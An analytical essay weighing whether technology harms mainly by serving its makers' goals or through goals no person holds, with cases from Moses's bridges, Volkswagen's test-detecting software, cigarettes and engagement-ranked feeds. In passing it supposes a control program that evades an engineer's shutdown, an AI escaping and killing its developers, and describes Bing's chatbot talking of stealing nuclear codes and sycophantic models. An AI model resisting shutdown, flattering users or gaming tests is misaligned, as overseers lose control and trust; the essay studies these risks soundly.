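# Whether technology does most harm by serving its makers' goals or by acting against its users

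## The two claims and the people a technology affects

Technology harms people in several ways. A machine can break, or someone can use a working machine to hurt others. A machine can also do exactly what its owner hoped at the expense of customers or strangers, and a machine that plans could, at least in principle, work towards an end that nobody wants. Writers on technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), disagree about which of these deserves the most worry. Much of the disagreement is between two claims. The first is that technology does most of its harm while doing what its designers, financiers, regulators or users want. The second is that the gravest danger comes from systems that pursue goals no person gave them.

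People feared that their creations would disobey them long before computers existed. Zimmerman (2026), in *Palladium Magazine*, finds this fear in the Jewish legend of the Golem, a figure of mud that protects the Jews of Prague and then escapes control. He contrasts the legend with Aristotle's view that a craft gets its purpose only from people. Both worries, about losing control of a technology and about the purposes people give it, now appear inside the AI industry. The Prindle Institute reports that when two senior researchers resigned from leading AI companies, the one at OpenAI cited the business model of AI and the one at Anthropic cited safety.

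### Harm from technology that does what someone wants

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of the first claim in 2021, when he told the journalist Ezra Klein that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism" (quoted in kottke.org's *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*). He thought the same of most fears about technology in general. He argued that people would fear a new technology much less if the whole world were run like Scandinavia, with universal health care, child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. The technology would be the same in that world, so the extra fear must come from what companies will do with it under American capitalism, chiefly lay people off to cut costs.

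Chiang said only that people in such a world could judge a technology on its merits, not that all technology would become benign. His thought experiment works well for unemployment, his main example, but less well for harms that a safety net cannot soften, such as those from a toxic fuel additive. It also measures fear, which can be much greater or smaller than the actual damage. Chiang has a separate reason for discounting runaway machines. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he has argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. A reader who rejects that argument can accept all his conclusions about Scandinavia and still fear runaway machines.

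Klein later amended the remark twice, in a column that Portside reprinted as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* He wrote that governments can also use AI for frightening ends, and that what people fear in capitalism is mostly society's failure to regulate it. With those amendments, the claim is about the goals of whoever controls a technology, whether a firm or a state, and no longer depends on one economic system.

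Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, ties the claim to the way AI works. In an extract from his book *The Means of Prediction* (2025), which Literary Hub published as *The story of humans versus machines*, he describes AI as software that maximises a measurable objective, such as clicks on an advertisement, which somebody has to choose. Kasy argues that when AI does harm, the algorithm has usually done its job well enough, but its objective suits the people who control the data, the computers and the expertise, and not everyone else. Computer scientists, he says, tend to look instead for an optimisation error, meaning that the system chose an action that failed to maximise its objective. His remedy is democratic control over the choice of objectives.

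Brian Kateman co-founded a charity that campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products. In his 2024 Los Angeles Times essay, *The real AI nightmare*, he called work on making AI do what humans want "probably a good thing", but argued that people should fear its success more than its failure. Humans want conflicting things, and some of them want terrible things. An AI system that faithfully carried out Vladimir Putin's or Kim Jong Un's idea of a good world would count as a success.

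*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), is the most explicit attempt to distinguish the two kinds of problem. When AI systems lack context, mix up facts or fall for stupid tricks, Schneier and Sanders call the problem technological. They treat who pays for the energy AI consumes, and whether publishers lose content and revenue to it, as questions of incentives. In their example, an AI assistant could free a doctor to spend longer with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times the patients and fire four colleagues. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. They also cite Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data with hydropower, as proof that developers with other incentives build something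 different. One model is enough to prove that, but it doesn't show how much harm such models would prevent if they became common.

Schneier and Sanders have trouble sorting sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. They list it among the technological problems, yet in the same paragraph they write that developers choose to train models that please users with flattery, which makes the cause at least partly an incentive. Their technological column consists of errors and bad habits, with no place for a capable system working towards a goal of its own, so the essay leaves the second claim largely unanswered.

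In its strongest form, the first claim is that people with interests others do not share decide what every technology does, and that most harm occurs because the technology serves those interests well. On this view, better engineering will not remove the harm, because the technology worked as designed. Some who hold this view add that talk of rebellious machines is itself harmful. *The Sociological Review* essay *Predicted benefits, proven harms* treats such talk as a smokescreen for the effects of existing AI. That may be a fair complaint about where public attention goes, but it has no bearing on whether the second claim is true.

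### Harm from goals that nobody holds

Three writers did much to shape the second claim as it now stands. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people who start a machine too fast for them to stop should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would still pursue similar intermediate ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *If We Succeed* (2022) that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and humans who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly.

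The word "gravest" refers to the size of the possible loss and whether anyone could undo it, not to how much harm such systems have done so far. The machine need not be conscious or malicious. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* quotes Russell, who attributes the risk to how unpredictable and perhaps irreversible it would be to deploy an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. So the claim could be true even if ordinary, obedient technology has done nearly all the damage to date.

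### The parties and what they want

Both claims depend on what people want from a technology, and the people involved want different things. Here, a *maker* is anyone who decides what a technology does, which covers its designers, the owners who sell it, and the financiers who attach conditions to their funding. A *user* is a person or organization that operates it for their own purposes. Regulators are a separate group because they decide what makers and users may do. A *third party* neither makes nor uses the technology but is affected by it.

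A sleep apnoea machine is a bedside pump that keeps a sleeper's airway open with a stream of air. In Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, Joseph Jones, a media scholar at West Virginia University, lists it among devices that spy on their owners. He writes that insurance companies monitor their clients' machines in order to deny coverage for improper use. The machine's designers want it to keep the patient breathing, and a health regulator wants it to be safe and effective. The patient wants to sleep, and wants the insurer to go on paying. Anyone who shares the bed is a third party and mostly wants quiet. The insurer wants evidence that the patient wears the mask, and a ground for refusing to pay if not. It is one of the makers to the extent that its money determines what the machine records and reports.

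When the patient keeps the mask on all night, one machine can meet everyone's goals. Those goals diverge when the patient pulls the mask off at two in the morning. The pump, sensor and data link all work, and the insurer receives an accurate report, but the patient may lose the machine because of it.

Third parties can be non-human, and Kateman's main example is farmed animals. Large producers such as Tyson Foods and Mowi have begun to test AI systems that feed animals, monitor their growth and control their behaviour with sounds or electric shocks. The maker and user of such a system can agree completely about it, because the harm falls on the animals, which have no say.

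### Whose goal drives the harmful behaviour

The two claims overlap as people usually word them. One is that technology does harm by serving its makers, and the other is that it does harm by acting against its users. The insurer's report in the sleep apnoea case does both, and so does a social media feed that holds a user's attention for longer than the user would choose. People can therefore cite the same facts as evidence for either claim.

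Asking whose goal the harmful behaviour advances separates the two claims better than asking who gets hurt, because users and strangers can suffer under either. *As-designed harm* is harm that a technology does while advancing a goal of its maker, regulator or user. *Contrary-goal harm* is harm that a system does while pursuing a goal that neither its maker nor its user holds. The insurer's report works against the user, but it is clearly as-designed harm because it advances the insurer's aim of paying less. On Schneier and Sanders's account, sycophancy is also as-designed harm, because flattery pleases customers and developers want customers to be pleased.

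People whose goals lead to harm may not want that harm. An insurer can want its clients to be healthy and still prefer not to pay for a machine they don't use. Whether people are responsible for harm they didn't want is a separate question. Reagle argues in *Digital complicity* (2018) that a company's preoccupation with growth does not necessarily excuse it for unintended damage.

Russell's version of the second claim depends on a distinction between the objective put into a machine and the goal its maker holds. The fixed objectives that he fears are, in his words, "ones that we ourselves have inserted". If inserting an objective were the same as holding a goal, every harm from such a machine would be as-designed, and the second claim would apply to none of them. In Wiener's example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, and it makes unsaleable bottles until he goes bankrupt.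 Output was his *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that a system works to raise in place of what its maker wants. Once the warehouse was full, more bottles advanced none of his goals, so the harm they caused was contrary-goal harm. If the same program had made the owner rich while the factory's waste poisoned a river, the harm would have been as-designed.

Here, a system has a goal if it selects its actions by whether they bring about some result. Russell's notion of an agent is broad enough to include thermostats, so having a goal is a matter of degree, and the question matters little for simple devices. It does matter for distinguishing contrary-goal harm from *malfunction*, which is a failure to perform the intended function that does not involve any goal of the system's own. A jammed valve that floods the factory floor is a malfunction. A control program causes contrary-goal harm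 if it reroutes power around the jam, and around the engineer's attempt to shut the line, to keep the bottle count rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, draws this line elsewhere, classifying possible loss of control as a malfunction alongside ordinary unreliability. That arrangement is sensible for a survey of risks, but it would merge two kinds of harm that must be kept separate to assess the second claim.

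*Misuse* is the use of a working technology to wrong others. A stranger who breaks into a home security camera to watch the family becomes its user, and his goal leads to the harm. Misuse therefore belongs with as-designed harm, even when the maker forbids it, though the label is awkward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, uses different categories. It defines misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Both definitions depend on the developer's intent, so a product that exploits its users on the developer's orders fits neither. The paper does not present its risk areas as exhaustive. It also includes structural risks, which are harms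 that arise from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems and that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented.

The choice of standard also affects *alignment*, the match between what an AI system tries to do and what a stated person or group wants it to do. That person or group is the *alignment target*, and without one the word has no definite meaning. In his column, Klein describes how the reporter Kevin Roose spent two hours in 2023 coaxing Microsoft's Bing chatbot into behaving strangely, until it talked of stealing nuclear codes and tried to persuade him that his marriage was dull. The chatbot was badly aligned that evening if the target was Microsoft, which wanted a polite search assistant. But Roose wanted a story and got one, and Klein suggests that with him as the target, the chatbot may have understood him perfectly.

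### Three meanings of "main harm"

"Most of its harm" and "the gravest danger" may be answers to different questions rather than competing answers to the same one. The main harm of technology could be the kind with the largest toll so far, the kind with the largest expected toll in future (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability), or the kind that includes the worst possible outcome, however unlikely.

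An example with invented figures shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a woman believes that as-designed harms have killed far more people to date than systems with contrary goals. She is almost certain that as-designed harms will continue to kill four million people a year for the next fifty years, or 200 million in total. She also believes there is a one per cent chance that an AI system with a goal of its own will kall all eight billion people alive, which adds 80 million expected deaths. She should name as-designed harm as both the largest toll so far and the largest expected toll, and contrary-goal harm as the worst possible outcome. These answers are consistent. If she raises her one per cent to anything above two and a half, contrary-goal harm becomes the largest expected toll, and her other two answers don't change. If she also counts people not yet born, this happens at a much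 lower probability.

Actual writers also mix the two claims. Wiener feared machines that take instructions too literally, but he also feared the people who would receive them. In a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that he and his colleagues could only give their science to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". Russell's essay on catastrophe begins its account of present concerns with cybercrime, surveillance, autonomous weapons and inequality, most of which are harms from technology working as designed. Near the end, he imagines people growing feeble because they asked for machines slightly more helpful than was good for them.

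The worst outcome could also come from technology that serves its makers' goals. Schneier and Sanders, in the Berkman Klein Center's *The fight against AI datacenters is important* (2026), call the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society today. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, argues that AI working as intended could irreversibly erode liberal democracy, even with no malicious actor. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI risks catastrophe, and that aligned AGI does too because of the people who would control it.

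Chiang spoke of "most" fears and Kasy wrote of what "usually" goes wrong, so both made claims about frequency, while Russell's claim is about how bad things could get. All three could be right. The two camps disagree about the expected future harm, and estimating it requires assigning a probability to an event with no precedent and weighing that event against harms that happen every year.

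## What it means for a technology to work as designed

How much harm technology does while working as designed depends on which effects count as part of the design. A maker can want an effect for its own sake (an *end*) or because it brings about something else (a *means*). A maker can also expect an effect without wanting it, or not expect it at all. Moral philosophers use the same distinctions when they ask whether killing civilians to end a war is worse than killing them as an expected side effect of bombing a factory.

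Suppose a town council wants shoppers to linger in its square. As a means to that end, it tries to stop people sleeping there by ordering benches with an iron armrest in the middle. The council knows that a traveller who feels faint won't be able to lie down either, but orders the benches anyway. It does not foresee that a man who used to sleep in the square will move to a lorry park, where a reversing lorry will break his leg.

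One can tell a means from an expected side effect by asking how the maker would react if the effect vanished and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a council installs benches designed to stop people sleeping on them, and the design also stops a traveller who feels faint from lying down. The council would consider the benches a failure if people found a way to sleep on them, but it would be pleased if the faint traveller found a way to lie down, because keeping that traveller from lying down was only a side effect.

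### How the claim grows and shrinks

If a harm counts as designed only when it is the maker's goal, almost no harm qualifies. Even a landmine's maker usually wants to defend a border or make a sale, and maiming people is a means to that. If harms used as a means also count, the definition covers weapons, the council's armrests and the insurer that monitors a breathing machine in order to refuse payment. This wider definition includes many harms but still leaves out most of the largest ones.

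Makers expect some harms that they do not want, such as the poisoning from leaded petrol and deaths in road crashes. The World Health Organization estimated that road crashes killed 1.19 million people in 2021. Car companies do not want those deaths, but they know that people will die in cars next year too. Whether technology does most of its harm as designed may therefore depend on how one classifies expected side effects, even before considering any disputed cases.

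Unforeseen effects are harder to classify, partly because they can become known while the product is still on sale. Manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe refrigerants from around 1930, and nobody knew that the gases could destroy the ozone layer until two chemists worked it out in 1974. Manufacturers therefore didn't foresee the damage from a can sold in 1960, but they had been warned about it by the time they sold one in 1980.

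The definition of as-designed harm covers all four kinds of effect, because it depends only on whether the behaviour that did the harm was advancing somebody's goal. CFCs were cooling food, as their makers and buyers wanted, so the damage they did was as-designed in 1960 too. If a bench collapses because a bolt has rusted through, the collapse is a malfunction, even if the council expected it.

This wide definition creates a problem for arguments like Ted Chiang's and Maximilian Kasy's. Chiang and Kasy want to show that powerful people accept harm to others for the sake of gain, but people can't accept a harm they have never thought of. Unforeseen harms support their argument only where a firm had a reason not to look for them. We should therefore record which of the four relations holds in each case, even though the definition covers all of them.

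### Whether an artefact can hold a purpose

To judge whether a technology works as designed, we need some way to find out what its makers intended. On one old view, the object itself can't reveal this, because technology is neutral and only the uses people make of it are good or bad. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes Noam Chomsky's version of this view, in which a hammer can be used either to build a house or to crush a skull.

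The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the view its fullest defence in a 2014 chapter, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action. He argues that if an artefact contained values, people should be able to observe them there. He sees bricks, stones and pavement in roads and bridges, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

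Heyndels accepts for the sake of argument that values in artefacts would have to be observable, and argues that they are. No one can tell from a list of a car's weights and shapes that it has malfunctioned, because malfunction makes sense only relative to what the car is for. Artefacts therefore have functions as well as physical properties. Investigators can discover these functions from evidence, as biologists discovered the function of the heart, and a function such as keeping homeless people off a bench brings a value with it.

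Heyndels has the stronger argument, but the disagreement matters less than the two sides suggest. Pitt agrees that people build artefacts with ends in mind. Even if the insurer's aim exists only at the insurer and not in the breathing machine, the machine still advances that aim, so the harm is as-designed. Heyndels warns that developers can use the claim that technology is neutral to evade responsibility, but Pitt's slogan gives them no excuse, since people also design and sell guns.

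### Winner's bridges and the reaper plant

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued the opposite case in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), using a main example that became one of the most repeated stories in the study of technology. Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s, built about two hundred low overpasses over Long Island's parkways. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, wrote that Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers depended on buses, so the bridges would keep them away from Jones Beach, the public beach Moses had created.

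Winner's other case is Cyrus McCormick's factory in Chicago, which made reaping machines for farmers. In the mid-1880s McCormick was fighting the moulders' union, and he spent about $500,000 on new, largely untried pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled men could run. The purchase made no sense as a way to save money, since the machines produced worse castings than the skilled moulders had, at higher cost. He got rid of them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

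McCormick intended the harm to the union as a means to an end, so it counts as designed on all but the narrowest definition. The case gives weaker support to Winner's thesis about artefacts. McCormick, who bought and ran the moulding machines, was their user, and the same machines in a foundry with no union would only have lost money, so Pitt could accept the whole account.

The bridges would be better evidence for Winner, because Moses is supposed to have built his purpose into them. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged that story in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999). He traced it to two interviews that Caro conducted decades after Moses began building. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured one with a yardstick at eleven feet. Joerges found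 no earlier source for the motive.

He also found an ordinary explanation for the height. American parks authorities barred buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles from parkways everywhere, with one exception he knew of, near Washington. Engineers told him taller bridges would have cost a great deal and served no permitted traffic. A railway and a dense network of ordinary roads already crossed Long Island, so the bridges did not seal off the beaches.

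The ban on buses weakens Caro's story less than Joerges supposes. A legislature can repeal a ban more easily than it can rebuild two hundred bridges, so if Moses wanted to keep buses out permanently, he had a reason to build the bridges low even with the ban in force. Joerges himself mentions in a footnote, citing Caro, that Moses may have enjoyed the thought of his bridges blocking public transport for decades after his death.

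The evidence of Moses's intent differs for each group that the bridges kept out. He meant to exclude trucks, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour (2022) writes was explicit in all the plans, though he calls the racial reading "pure ideology". Moses also knew, by 1951 at the latest, that poor families had trouble reaching his beaches. Joerges quotes a report in which Moses complained that an 80-cent fare was driving them to overcrowded Coney Island. He therefore foresaw the exclusion of the poor, whether or not he wanted it. The claim that he set the height of the bridges to exclude black people rests on the word of Shapiro and Koppelman. Joerges calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a structural racist, but finds no explicitly racist scheme.

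Heyndels points out that the philosophical dispute doesn't depend on whether Winner's account of the bridges is historically accurate. Pitt holds that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so even a hypothetical bridge of the kind Winner described would refute him. But the history matters a good deal to the claim that technology *usually* does harm by serving its makers, because a claim about frequency has to be supported by actual cases.

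Winner did not think that plots were the most important cases. His essay also describes a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers, that only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973. Nobody conspired against the small growers, but anyone who compared the machine's price with a small farm's income could have foreseen the result.

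### The purpose of a system

One school of thought proposes to do without arguments about what Moses intended, which can go on indefinitely. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and a leading figure in cybernetics (the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations), held that the purpose of a system is what it does. In a 2001 address, published in 2002 as *What is cybernetics?*, he recommended this maxim as a better starting point than the good intentions people like to attribute to a system.

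In one of his own examples, Beer waited a long time for a car part because the manufacturer moved spares slowly from one repair shop to another. The company may have seen this as a way to tie up little money in stock, but Beer, whose car kept developing new faults in the meantime, saw a system for not supplying spare parts. He accepted that observers assign a system its purpose, a qualification that later users of the maxim often drop. In *Systems*, Dash (2024) recommends assuming that a system's outputs are "precisely what it was designed to do".

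The psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in a 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, mostly by showing that it leads to absurd conclusions. It implies that a cancer hospital that cures about two-thirds of its patients has the purpose of curing two-thirds of them, when the hospital is trying to cure everyone and finds it hard. It also implies that the New York bus system exists to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, when the buses are meant to move people and pollute in the process. Alexander complains that in practice, people pick the effect they like least and call it the purpose.

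His readers sent in many defences of the maxim, and he answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, which uses the maxim's initials. The best defence came from a commenter called Rob, who pointed out that Beer spent his working life with clients whose systems failed year after year, and that these clients defended the systems by restating what they were for. Rob argued that people who know what a system does and keep it running have tacitly accepted the result as its real purpose, and can no longer appeal to another one.

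Rob is right about acceptance but not about purpose. When a manager reads the accident figures and changes nothing, the accidents become foreseen, but they do not become a means or an end. The transport authority would be delighted if its buses stopped emitting carbon dioxide, but it would have no reason to run them if they stopped carrying passengers. Alexander grants that repeated failure is a reason to *consider* a hidden purpose. That weaker advice keeps most of what was useful in Beer's maxim while allowing that the problem may simply be difficult.

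The maxim that a system's purpose is whatever it does is especially damaging to the claim that technology mostly does harm as designed, because it makes the claim true by definition. Collapsing would be part of the purpose of a rusted bench that collapsed, and killing its developers would be part of the purpose of an AI system that escaped and killed them. All harm would count as designed, whatever evidence anyone collected.

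Another reading supports the opposite claim with just as little evidence. One of Alexander's commenters cites the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that a system's purpose can be deduced from its behaviour even if nobody ever stated it. The commenter adds that some systems seem to work towards goals no one intended, such as capitalism's effect on the climate. If such a goal belongs to the system and not to any person, climate change counts as contrary-goal harm. Deciding whether people hold a goal requires evidence about people, including what they wrote, what they paid for and what they did when the effect changed.

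### Volkswagen's emissions software

There is unusually good evidence of what Volkswagen's diesel cars were designed to do. Between 2008 and 2015 the company sold about 482,000 cars in the United States with software that could recognise an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, the car drives on rollers and nobody turns the wheel. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to forty times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

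The company had first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, in effect claiming a malfunction. The statement of facts it accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017 contradicts this. Supervisors had realised that they could not build a diesel that met the new American limits and would also sell well enough. When exhaust parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in the low-emission test mode for too long on the road. They then made the software better at telling road driving from a laboratory test.

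Nitrogen oxides help to form fine particles and ozone, which contribute to heart and lung disease. In *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (2015), Barrett, Speth, Eastham and colleagues estimated that the excess emissions up to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States (plausible range 10 to 150), or roughly one for every 8,000 cars. A similar 2017 analysis by Chossière and colleagues estimated about 1,200 early deaths across Europe from 2.6 million cars sold in Germany alone. These figures come from models of air chemistry and disease, so no one can identify the individual people who died.

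Volkswagen's goal was to sell cars, and deceiving the regulator was a means to it. The extra emissions were an expected side effect, since the engineers would have been happy to get the same sales without them. It is less clear whether the engineers expected the deaths. Anyone who works on emissions knows that the limits exist to protect health, but there is no record of whether any particular engineer thought about someone dying.

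| What counts as "as designed" | False test results | Excess nitrogen oxides | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends only | No | No | No |
| Ends and means | Yes | No | No |
| Ends, means and expected side effects | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Any effect of behaviour that advances someone's goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beer's maxim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Beer's maxim would have helped an investigator at the start, because what the cars did on the road was a better guide than what the company said about them. But it fails as an account of what the cars were for, because it treats the deaths as their purpose just as much as the sales, and no one at Volkswagen wanted the deaths.

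Volkswagen's drivers had little to complain about until the emissions cheating was exposed. Unlike Boeing's flight-control software, which worked against its pilots, Volkswagen's software gave drivers the acceleration and fuel economy they had paid for. But Volkswagen cheated the buyers who chose a "clean diesel" to pollute less, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in the purchase.

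The regulator's position shows an ambiguity in the claim that technology does most of its harm while doing what designers, financiers, regulators or users want. If a harmful technology has to suit all of these groups, Volkswagen's cars are a counterexample, because the regulator wanted clean air and got a false reading. Most writers who make the claim require it to suit only one group. The cars are then a clear example, but so is almost every product ever sold. The distinction affects the remedy, because American law already limited these emissions and the regulator wanted to enforce the limit, but it lacked a routine test that the car could not recognise. The European Union has required emissions tests on the open road for new car models since September 2017.

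## Products that serve their makers at the user's expense

Cigarettes, unlike Volkswagen's diesels, do most of their damage to the people who buy them. The manufacturers' design choices are unusually well documented because the American government sued the companies.

In August 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, DC, decided *United States v. Philip Morris*, a civil racketeering case against the largest American cigarette companies. She found that they had designed cigarettes to control nicotine precisely and deliver enough to create and sustain addiction. They did this through the blend of tobacco, the filter, the paper and additives such as ammonia, which makes smoke taste less harsh. A lawyer at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, had written in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies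 nevertheless told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The companies also sold "light" cigarettes with holes in the filter. Laboratory smoking machines drew fresh air through the holes and recorded little tar, but smokers covered the holes with their lips and fingers, or inhaled more deeply, until they got the nicotine they were used to. Kessler found that the companies knew this and still presented light cigarettes as the healthier choice.

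The nicotine dose in cigarettes strongly affects how much people smoke. In *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes* (2015), Donny and colleagues gave 840 smokers either their usual brand or cigarettes with a set nicotine content. After six weeks, people with an ordinary dose were smoking about 21 cigarettes a day, and people with the lowest dose about 15.

In a 2015 US government survey, 68 per cent of adult smokers wanted to quit, but only about 7 per cent had recently managed it. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005) used American and Canadian surveys and found that the people most likely to smoke were happier when taxes were higher, which makes sense if many of them want help to stop. This seems to conflict with *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988), which argues that people can weigh the future harms of a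 habit before they take it up. If that is right, cigarette companies sell people what they want, and a higher tax should make smokers worse off by raising the price.

Cigarette companies relied on addiction for their profits, since they would have lost sales if customers could have stopped at will. Lung cancer was an expected side effect, and the companies would have preferred to sell the same number of cigarettes without it.

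### How a proxy parts from the user's interest

A company can profit from its customers' weaknesses without anyone planning it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, got about 98 per cent of its 2024 revenue from advertising, and it can show more advertisements to people who spend longer on its apps. Revenue responds slowly to design changes and is hard to trace to any one of them, so engineers at such a company use a proxy that changes within days, such as minutes of use, clicks, or the number of people who return the next day. They test a change on a random sample of users and keep it if the proxy rises.

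Suppose a video app starts playing the next episode automatically, and average viewing rises from 50 minutes an evening to 58. One viewer is glad he doesn't have to reach for the remote control. Another meant to be asleep by eleven and is annoyed with himself in the morning. Both raise the average and see more advertisements, so the company keeps the change. After a few hundred such tests, the app has many features its users like and some they would rather be without, and the company may not know which are which.

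This method works well when users can judge what they are getting and act on that judgement, as when a café with bad coffee loses its customers. It works badly when people can't see the harm, as with light cigarettes, or when they see it but can't stop using the product.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that good intentions would not be enough to fix this. In their model, each user has both impulsive and considered preferences. A platform that infers what users want from what they do can increase their engagement while making them less happy, even if the platform is run by a charity that cares only about their happiness.

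The charity's case would resemble Wiener's bottle factory, because the extra minutes would advance nobody's goal. A company that sells advertising earns money from those minutes, so the harm they do comes from the product working as designed. The company also has less reason than the charity to look for the mistake.

### How engagement ranking works

Early social media feeds mostly showed the newest posts first. Most large platforms now use *engagement ranking*, which orders posts by how likely each user is to react to them. Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code in 2023, so outsiders can see how it worked. When a user opened the app, the software picked about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour estimated the probability that the user would like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplied each probability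 by a fixed weight, added up the results and, after some filtering, put the posts with the highest totals near the top.

Twitter's engineers chose the weights. In April 2023, a like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5, and a request to see less of something for minus 74. The table applies these weights to two posts, using invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight | A cousin's holiday photo | An insult aimed at a politician |
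|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 5% |
| Ask to see less | −74 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Total score | | 0.185 | 0.547 |

The insult easily ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it and might complain about it. Twitter's decision to value a reply 27 times as much as a like was enough to cause this, even if nobody there preferred insults.

Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that from 2017 Facebook's ranking gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation and abuse. In September 2020 Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content but used Facebook as much as before, so at least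 by that measure the company had gained nothing from the harm.

### Whether users want what they get

Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They used a browser extension to collect the top posts in each person's ranked feed and the newest posts from accounts that person followed. Of the political posts in the ranked feed, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46 per cent and 38 per cent respectively.

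Users slightly preferred the posts ranked by engagement overall, but they did not prefer the political ones, which made them feel worse about the other side. When the researchers re-sorted the posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. A possible drawback is that the new order may have shown people more posts that agreed with their own politics. The audit covers only one platform in one month, but its results suggest that engagement ranking serves users fairly well on most subjects and badly on politics.

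Researchers can also find out what an app does for people by paying them to give it up. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran an experiment with roughly 1,700 American Facebook users, paying a randomly chosen group $102 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, which they spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on political issues. After the experiment, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

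Most participants had wanted a substantial sum to give up Facebook for a month, which suggests that it was not simply bad for them. The $102 payment also excluded anyone who wanted more, and so probably many of the people most attached to Facebook.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment that looked for self-control problems in phone use. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use for several weeks in 2020. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid one group to cut its use for three weeks, and this group kept using its phones less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if the apps are habit-forming. Another group got a tool for setting daily limits on its future use instead of money. People without self-control problems would have little reason to use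 such a tool, but this group cut its use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.

From these results the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The estimate depends on their economic model and on volunteers studied during a pandemic, so the exact figure is less reliable than the 22 minutes. If it is roughly right, people in a calmer moment would choose to keep most of the time they spend on these apps but cut nearly a third.

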